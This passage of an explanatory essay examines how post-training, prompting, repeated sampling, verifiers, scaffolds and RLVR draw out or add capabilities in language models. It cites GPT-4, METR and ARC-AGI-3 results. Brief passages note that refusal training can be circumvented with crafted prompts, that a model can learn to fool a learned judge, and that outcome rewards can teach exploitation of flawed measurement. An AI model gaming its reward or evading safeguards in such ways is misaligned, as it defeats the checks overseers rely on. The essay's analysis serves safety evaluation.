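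GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7% across the exams, and the tuned model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the abilities GPT-4 showed on them came mainly from pretraining. On some individual exams, the two models' scores differed much more.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
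| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Medical self-assessment | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

After RLHF, GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chance can explain most of these changes because many of the exams are short. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the rise from 20% to 32% is three more correct answers, and the drop in microeconomics is four fewer out of 30. These results don't show that RLHF improved GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry or reduced its knowledge of economics. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way on the average difference. That is enough to rule out a large overall change, but not a small one.

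OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other written answers. It asked for each answer with a plain request, which would probably have favoured the model tuned to follow instructions. Leaving these answers out was sensible, but the published comparison therefore covers only the format in which tuning adds the least.

OpenAI found a different pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, an earlier model, but improved a great deal after RLHF. A model trained to predict text tends to repeat popular sayings because people write them so often. The base model may well have already learned the correct answers, with RLHF making it more likely to give them. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the test questions, so some of the improvement could have come from training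 on them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A little tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot without changing its exam scores, so tuning may teach very little besides style. *LIMA* (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

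The researchers tested this by collecting 1,000 prompts with responses, some from question-and-answer websites and some written by hand. The prompts covered varied subjects, and the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. They trained a base model with 65 billion weights on these examples with the ordinary supervised loss, without reinforcement learning or human comparisons. This data suited the hypothesis because varied prompts with responses in a uniform style mostly teach a model how to respond.

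Lin and colleagues went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and left the weights unchanged. Their method, URIAL, uses a prompt to make an untuned model behave like an assistant. *OpenScholar* (2024) quotes them as saying that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Prompting is cleaner evidence than tuning on 1,000 examples because the model stays exactly as it was after pretraining. However, it can only reveal abilities that a prompt can reach, and it doesn't show what longer or different training might add.

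The main challenge comes from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). Researchers tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and others on 1,000 examples from a specific task, either school mathematics or questions whose answers require combining several facts. The specialised models did far better on their own tasks than the general one. Studies such as *LIMA* had reported how often judges preferred one model's responses to another's. A model can win such comparisons with well-presented wrong answers, which are less likely to earn points on mathematics problems.

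This is strong evidence that a general assistant's style does not bring out everything a model can do, but weaker evidence that the mathematics examples created an ability. A thousand solved problems might have taught the model some mathematics, or they might have taught it to write out its working step by step, which it could already do but seldom did. Testing the base model with a few solved problems in its prompt, or with many attempts per question, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, a defender of the hypothesis can call working step by step a format, but "superficial" is a poor name for a format that contributes much to solving the problem.

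Li and Liu suggest a more limited position, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. They accept that training in instruction following, format and style often just makes the base model's existing behaviour more consistent, while supervised tuning on richer demonstrations can go beyond that behaviour. The hypothesis would then describe tuning on one kind of data fairly well, but not post-training in general. A 2023 result from tuning on 1,000 friendly responses is weak evidence about the effects of later tuning a model on millions of solutions to difficult problems.

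### Abilities that tuning hides or removes

Reweighting can also make a response rarer. Suppose a base model gives a certain kind of response 30% of the time and the reward model scores it 1 point below the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.2$, training reduces its frequency to about 0.3%. A tester who samples ten responses would probably conclude that the model cannot produce it, but a thousand samples would very likely include it.

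Developers can deliberately change a model's default behaviour by training it to refuse certain requests, but the underlying ability can remain. An early version of GPT-4 gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, while the version OpenAI released declined the same request. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but acknowledged that people could still get around the restrictions with prompts designed to do so. The training had left at least some of the ability in place, so anyone who measured the released model's danger by ordinary requests would have underestimated it.

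Other losses are side effects. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave an 80% chance were right about 80% of the time. After post-training, it was much less calibrated. This is unsurprising, since the reweighting formula multiplies the model's probabilities by a factor that depends on what people like. The weights might still contain the information, but the tuned model's probabilities no longer show it.

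Some people who used the GPT-4 base model for writing have also reported that it worked out who they were from a few paragraphs of a draft. These are anecdotes without controls, and a famous writer's style is easier to recognise than most. But they illustrate how an ability could go unnoticed. Training a chatbot to avoid unsupported claims can make it less likely to guess a stranger's identity, and standard tests seldom include that task.

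It is harder to say what happened when InstructGPT did worse on some academic tests. Reinforcement learning alone made it worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, translating French into English and choosing sensible endings for short passages. Raising $\beta$, the weight of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in some of the original pretraining text worked better. It reduced the declines on every test and raised the score for choosing endings above GPT-3's, although reading comprehension and translation remained below GPT-3's level. The penalty probably failed because training applied it only to responses to customers' prompts, so the model's behaviour on other kinds of text could drift without being penalised.

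Recent evidence suggests that supervised tuning causes more of this damage than reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied each method to the same partly pretrained models and tested the results on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Supervised tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. The drop is some evidence against the hypothesis that tuning only selects a format. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that benchmark scores depend partly on format, so a model that has learned a new way of answering may lose points without losing knowledge. Retesting with better prompts, or after a little further tuning, would show whether the knowledge was still there.

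### Best performance before and after tuning

The GPT-4 exams are the best evidence here that RLHF leaves raw competence unchanged, but they cover only one attempt per question with a good prompt. We also can't be sure they isolate RLHF's effect, because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training. This problem is common. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compares Meta's base models with their tuned versions and warns that the difference combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on output formats. Meta has not released the versions in between. The study also had to test both kinds of model by having them continue a series of numbers, because the base models did not reliably produce answers in a structured format.

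As in the bookkeeping example, changing the budget can reverse the conclusion. For the model that went from 2% to 75%, tuning makes a large difference if the model gets 10 attempts but almost none if it gets 200, because the untuned model then has a 98% chance of giving at least one correct answer.

The choice of budget matters even more for longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The model completes the whole task about once in five billion attempts. If tuning raises the reliability of each step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Tuning has not taught the model any new step, but a task that was outside anyone's budget now takes only a few tries. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so the actual difference would be smaller. But FLAN, InstructGPT and the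 GPT-4 exams all tested single responses, and a technique that looks like pure elicitation on a single response could still create an ability to do long tasks.

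## Gains from prompting, repeated attempts and scaffolds

If a model does better with a different prompt, more attempts or better software around it, training cannot explain the gain, because the model's weights are the same. These gains are the clearest evidence of how much ability a model can leave unused. However, some of the gain may come from outside the model, since a prompt can supply information and a scaffold can include tools or a second model.

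### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Suppose someone asks how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 17 boxes of 24 and sells 9 pencils. A model that answers at once has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its working first. Once it has written that 17 times 24 is 408, that number is in the text it uses to predict the next step.

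In 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before each new question. They tested it on Google's PaLM models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that on two sets of mathematics problems, the prompts raised the score of a model with 62 billion weights by more than switching to one with 540 billion did. The gains were smaller on other mathematics benchmarks, and larger models usually gained more.

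Solved examples might teach a model how to do a problem as well as get it to show its working. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reduced this concern by showing that a simple instruction to think step by step, without examples, was enough to make models reason in steps. The instruction contains no mathematics, so any mathematics in the response has to come from the weights. This supports the use of "elicits" in the title of the paper by Wei's group.

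Users seldom need to ask for reasoning now, because OpenAI trains its current models to write private reasoning before they reply. Adding the instruction to such a model's prompt would reveal little about how much unused ability the model has.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to ask again. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

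$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 50% with 69, and about 92% with 256 ($1 - 0.99^{256}$).

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that averages a 1% success rate across 100 tasks might have a 1% chance on each, and it would then solve about 92 of them if given 256 attempts per task. Or it might always solve one task and never solve the other 99, and 256 attempts would add nothing. The single-attempt average is the same in both cases, so finding out how much repetition helps requires running the attempts.

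Repeated attempts help only if the user has a way to pick out a correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 256 attempts will produce two or three correct answers on average, but an answer picked at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer works well when correct attempts agree and mistakes differ from one another. At a 1% success rate, though, one popular mistake could easily outnumber the correct answers.

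Programming is well suited to repeated attempts because software can run each one. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, generates thousands of programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues note that a version with 300 million weights and a million samples per problem outperformed one with 9 billion weights and a thousand samples. The larger model took about 100 times as much computation to train.

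Imperfect checks help much less than one might expect. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones. If 1% of the model's attempts are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%$$

More attempts don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. For that share to reach about 90%, the check would have to accept only one in a thousand wrong answers. The check has to be more accurate on tasks that are harder for the model.

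### Reward models that pick the answer

When no program can check an answer, a reward model can rank the attempts. OpenAI researchers tried this on school mathematics in 2021. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training questions, then fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On test questions, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each question and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. It did better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights that did not use a verifier.

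That verifier learned only from whether each final answer was correct. Solutions that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct, and the labels on wrong solutions didn't show where the error was. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach, called outcome supervision, with process supervision, which gives the reward model feedback on every step.

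The researchers started from the GPT-4 base model and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions so that it would write one step per line. This stage was meant to teach the format and no new skills. The resulting model, called the generator, wrote all the solutions. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of them as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. For example, ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. The researchers did not train the generator on these scores.

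The step-scoring model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, the math benchmark, when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both the final-answer model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Some MATH problems might have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, so Lightman and colleagues also used questions from recent exams, with 100 attempts at each.

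| Exam | Questions | Step scoring | Final-answer scoring | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On three of the four exams, the final-answer model did worse than choosing the most common answer, so using a reward model to select answers is not always better than voting. The exception was a mathematics competition, where correct answers were probably too rare for voting to work well. Step scoring also regularly found correct solutions to MATH problems that the generator solved only a few per cent of the time. The generator could already write those solutions, but a user asking once would almost never have seen one.

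The large models' training sets differed in size and in how the researchers chose the solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues gave every reward model the same solutions and varied only the feedback, which came from the large step-scoring model instead of human labellers. The models trained on step feedback did better at every dataset size. This is better evidence that the kind of feedback mattered, though other researchers had earlier found little difference in final performance on easier school mathematics.

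Lightman and colleagues had a safety reason for preferring step feedback. Rewarding only the result can teach a model to exploit flaws in how people measure results, whereas rewarding each step favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, which is known as an alignment tax. Step feedback performed better than feedback on results alone, so Lightman and colleagues called the tax negative and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt the method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* limited the claim to "at least in the math domain".

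On a forum page also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a commenter objected that the experiments were about improving or eliciting capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy. The objection is fair, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the generator on the step scores and so could not find out whether such training makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. They measured the gain in performance but only argued that the method improves safety. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, the method has a capability externality because it makes a system better at reasoning, whatever the researchers' motive.

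It is also only partly elicitation. The generator's weights stayed the same during testing, but the system included a second large model trained on 800,000 human judgements. Someone with only the generator and no way to check mathematics could not have got the same results.

Step scoring has been harder to use outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model takes actions in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A step-scoring model is also a learned judge, which a model can learn to fool during training. RLVR's automatic checks avoid this problem for final answers.

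### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. To compare techniques across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues ask how much extra training computation would have bought the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ reaches a score $p^*$ with some technique, and a model of the same family would need computation $C'$ to reach $p^*$ without it. Then

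$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The published results often give only a lower bound on the gain. The small model with a verifier beat a model trained with about 26 times as much computation, so the verifier's gain was more than 26. In other cases, Davidson and colleagues assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation. In the step-scoring study, a generator with about 200 times as much pretraining scored 20 points higher under final-answer scoring, while switching to step scoring added about 8 points. The estimated gain is therefore $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

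| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Verifier choosing from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
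| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If these figures are roughly right, people who can't afford to train a leading model can still improve one considerably.

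There are good reasons to distrust the individual figures. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks where it does best. The measure also gives very large values when extra training barely helps, because it divides by the effect of that training. For one model that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH when combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

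Chain-of-thought prompting shows how much the estimates depend on the models and benchmarks used. The estimated gain of 9 came from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. That made scaling look less effective than it was and so inflated the gain. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models on eight other benchmarks and got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful estimate. The newer benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where written reasoning helps most. A gain of 1.5 is still useful, since it requires adding only a sentence to the prompt.

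InstructGPT's gain depends almost entirely on what one measures. Its training produced a compute-equivalent gain in the thousands when people judged how well models followed instructions, which is what OpenAI had trained it for, but no gain on many academic tests. The first result reflects default performance, while the second is closer to raw competence. Compute-equivalent gain can express either one, but it doesn't distinguish techniques that bring out an existing ability from those that add a new one. Davidson and colleagues' survey uses the same scale for techniques that only change the prompt and for a small model that learned from a larger model's explanations.

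### METR's agents

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured some of these effects directly. It wanted to know how much more capable a model might become if other people worked on getting more out of it after a safety test. METR (2024) used 195 tasks, including fixing a broken server, building a simple website and answering hard science questions. Each model ran as an agent, meaning a scaffold let it repeatedly choose an action, such as running a command, and see the result.

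With a basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further post-training, completed 30%. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for editing files and browsing the web, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, though chance could explain the increase. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

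RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on OpenAI's multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training multiplied the success rate on METR's tasks by six. The two tests used different prompts and probably different tuned versions of the model, but one would expect a gap like this if small improvements at each step compound over a long task.

METR spent only a day or two looking for prompts that would make the base model work as an agent, so 5% is probably well below its best. More effort would have narrowed the gap that OpenAI's post-training appeared to close. METR may also have understated how much outsiders can improve GPT-4, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and did not try several obvious techniques. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically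 better.

A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* made a similar point with rough, informal figures for a later model, Claude 4 Opus. The model scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, with only a command line, and 74% with a fuller setup. These figures agree with METR's.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scaffolds can matter far more than this when the plain scaffold takes away something the model relies on. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, deliberately tests every model with the same plain scaffold.

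In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

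ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, and in September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, but the model reached them at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before acting.

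| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less to run, so an overall budget in dollars would favour the higher-scoring setup.

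The 99.9% figure is the better estimate of Astra's raw competence at these games. The provider's harness preserves what the model has seen and worked out, and it does not contain the rules of any game or a method for solving them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

Only the lower score, 62.7%, can be compared with other scores from the Standard harness, because that harness puts every company's model under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large and which the harness can't account for. ARC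 Prize also thinks that a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games while managing its own notes. On that view, the test should measure, among other things, how well a system decides what to remember.

Harnesses need some limit on what they may contain, since a program with the solutions written into it would give any model a perfect score. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that are made for ARC-AGI-3 or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This rule is sensible but becomes harder to apply as harnesses grow. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially, using an open-source harness that the developers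 also offer for ordinary work. The developers have an interest in promoting their harness, and the result still needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, the official score was far below what Opus 5 could do.

### Whether tools add an ability

A tool can add something from outside the model, unlike keeping the model's own reasoning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no such help. That is right for comparing Astra with people, but most of the skill was the model's, because Astra wrote the programs itself and the computer only ran them quickly and without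 errors.

A useful test is to imagine a person doing the tool's job by hand. Someone following Astra's programs with pencil and paper would eventually get the same routes through the maze, which suggests that the tool made an existing ability practical. A search engine, however, gives the system an ability that the model alone lacks, because it supplies facts from elsewhere. Without it, the model couldn't reliably produce yesterday's news, no matter how many attempts it made.

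Laboratory equipment falls between eliciting an existing ability and creating a new one. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built on GPT-4 that searched the web, planned chemical experiments and controlled a machine that handles liquids. They could not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for the machine, because a language model can't synthesise anything without it. But GPT-4 with a web search could already plan the experiments, and a chemist could have followed the same plan by hand, so the machine removed the need for the chemist. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. A tester who wants to know what someone could do with the model has to test the whole system.

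## When training creates an ability the model lacked

Gains from training are harder to interpret than gains from prompts and scaffolds, because training can bring out an existing ability, build a new one, or do both. The sharpest dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model learns only from its own solutions, which software checks, so it isn't obvious where a new ability could come from.

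### How RLVR works

The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses $y$ to each problem $x$, and the checker gives each response a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

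A common algorithm called GRPO compares each response with the others to the same problem. For response $i$ in a group it calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one response out of eight is correct, it gets about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

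A model can therefore learn directly only from problems it sometimes solves, which is a good reason to expect training to elicit abilities it already has. But practice on those problems could also make it better at problems it had never solved, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

### Base models with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They tested these on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, an American competition, with k up to 128 on some sets and 1,024 on others.

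With one attempt, the models trained with RLVR always did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

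They also ran their own training on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 competition problems and keeping 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
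| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the model's single-attempt score on the test problems and lowered its score at 256 attempts by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by only about 3 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4. The model kept improving on its training problems during those steps, so some of the later loss looks like overfitting. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, and all six scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems at 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. This experiment is good evidence that RLVR did not expand the set of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, but weaker evidence that RLVR necessarily shrinks that set.

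On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this for only two problems. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not do this very well. With every algorithm they tried, the trained model's single-attempt score on the test problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

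Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect from RLVR. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every k. This agrees with Li and Liu's point that the effect of supervised tuning depends on where the demonstrations come from.

Reinforcement learning has taught other programs to play Go better than any person, starting from no knowledge of the game. Yue and colleagues suggest that it is so limited here because there are too many possible texts to search. Pretraining makes the search manageable by guiding the model towards sensible responses, but it also confines the search, since responses far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

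### Guessed answers

A mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who knew no mathematics and guessed at random would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Pass@1024 on this exam can therefore be high without any reasoning.

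Guessing could even make the base model overtake the trained one. A base model that gives hundreds of different answers will sometimes give the right one by chance. If RLVR makes the model more consistent, it may give the same wrong answer 1,024 times. The trained model would then score lower at large k without having lost any ability.

Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand to rule out lucky guesses. On the school arithmetic set, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed questions that the model could occasionally answer without working, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved seven of the hardest ones, of which five had at least one valid solution and one was ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four of them validly. The programming results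 followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full set of tests are very hard to guess. So guessing doesn't explain the whole finding, though the hand checks on the AIME cover too few problems to estimate how much it contributes there.

Evidence on the other side has the same problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights using an unusual variant of RLVR. Each training prompt included a wrong solution to a different problem, written by a smaller model. These drafts were meant to make the larger model explore more widely, and the test prompts did not include them. At 1,024 attempts, the score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on the 2025 AIME and from 62.7% to 71.7% on the 2026 AIME. The trained model also scored higher at every smaller number of attempts. Deng treats 13 problems that went from never solved to sometimes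 solved as cases of capability creation.

Those 13 cases are weaker than they sound. Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and calculating how often a random subset of $k$ samples would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Deng drew 2,048 samples per problem in each of two runs. With $k = 1024$, one correct answer in 2,048 gives a score of 50%. One of the most striking cases rose from 0% to 84.4%, or about six correct answers in 4,096 samples, where random guessing would produce about four. Another problem rose from 0% to 100%, which is harder to attribute to luck. The original model's score of 58.4% is below the expected score for random guessing, so at this $k$ the exam provides little evidence about either model's reasoning. The method may still work, but showing that would require checking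 the solutions as well as the answers.

### Learning to combine skills

A better test uses tasks that the model can't have seen in pretraining and whose answers are hard to guess. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of characters. To take a made-up example, $f$ might reverse a string and $g$ might double its last letter, so that $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "cbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions with supervised training, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them.

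After training on combinations of at most two functions, the model could work out combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task without further practice in combining, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Supervised training on the same data produced none of these results. The gains on longer combinations are hard to explain as reweighting of solutions the model already had.

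However, the result depended on what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained only on single functions became excellent at those but still failed to combine them. They also think that findings like Yue and colleagues' hold only where the base model already does well given many attempts, since there is little left to gain. That is a fair criticism of a test set where the base model reaches 96% in 256 attempts. It applies less well to the 821 competition problems, because the base model left about 31% of those unsolved and RLVR made no real progress on them.

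Later experiments give conflicting results on how much the model must know beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested problems that chain together calculations in an unfamiliar number system. Reinforcement learning led to large gains on problems with three to five parts if the supervised training had included some two-part problems. Without those examples it led to no gain, although the model could do each part separately. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, also found that a model could master two skills separately through reinforcement learning and still fail when a solution required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though practicing combined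 tasks also improves the individual skills.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, got a more optimistic result. They trained models from three families only on one-operation problems from four made-up algebraic systems, such as a simplified cipher machine and a code for knitting instructions, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Among the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight afterwards. On those problems, the average success rate rose from 0 to 60%.

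Their explanation is the compounding of errors, which also made the 100-step task so sensitive to small improvements. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, independently, it completes all five with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

and it will usually fail 128 times in a row. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, or about one success in six attempts. Across Wang and colleagues' models, the product of the accuracies on single steps predicted accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

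Practice on single operations sufficed here but not in *OMEGA*, probably because Wang and colleagues' longer problems repeat the same operation. A model that can combine two elements only has to repeat that step, whereas a problem that needs two different skills also requires working out how they fit together.

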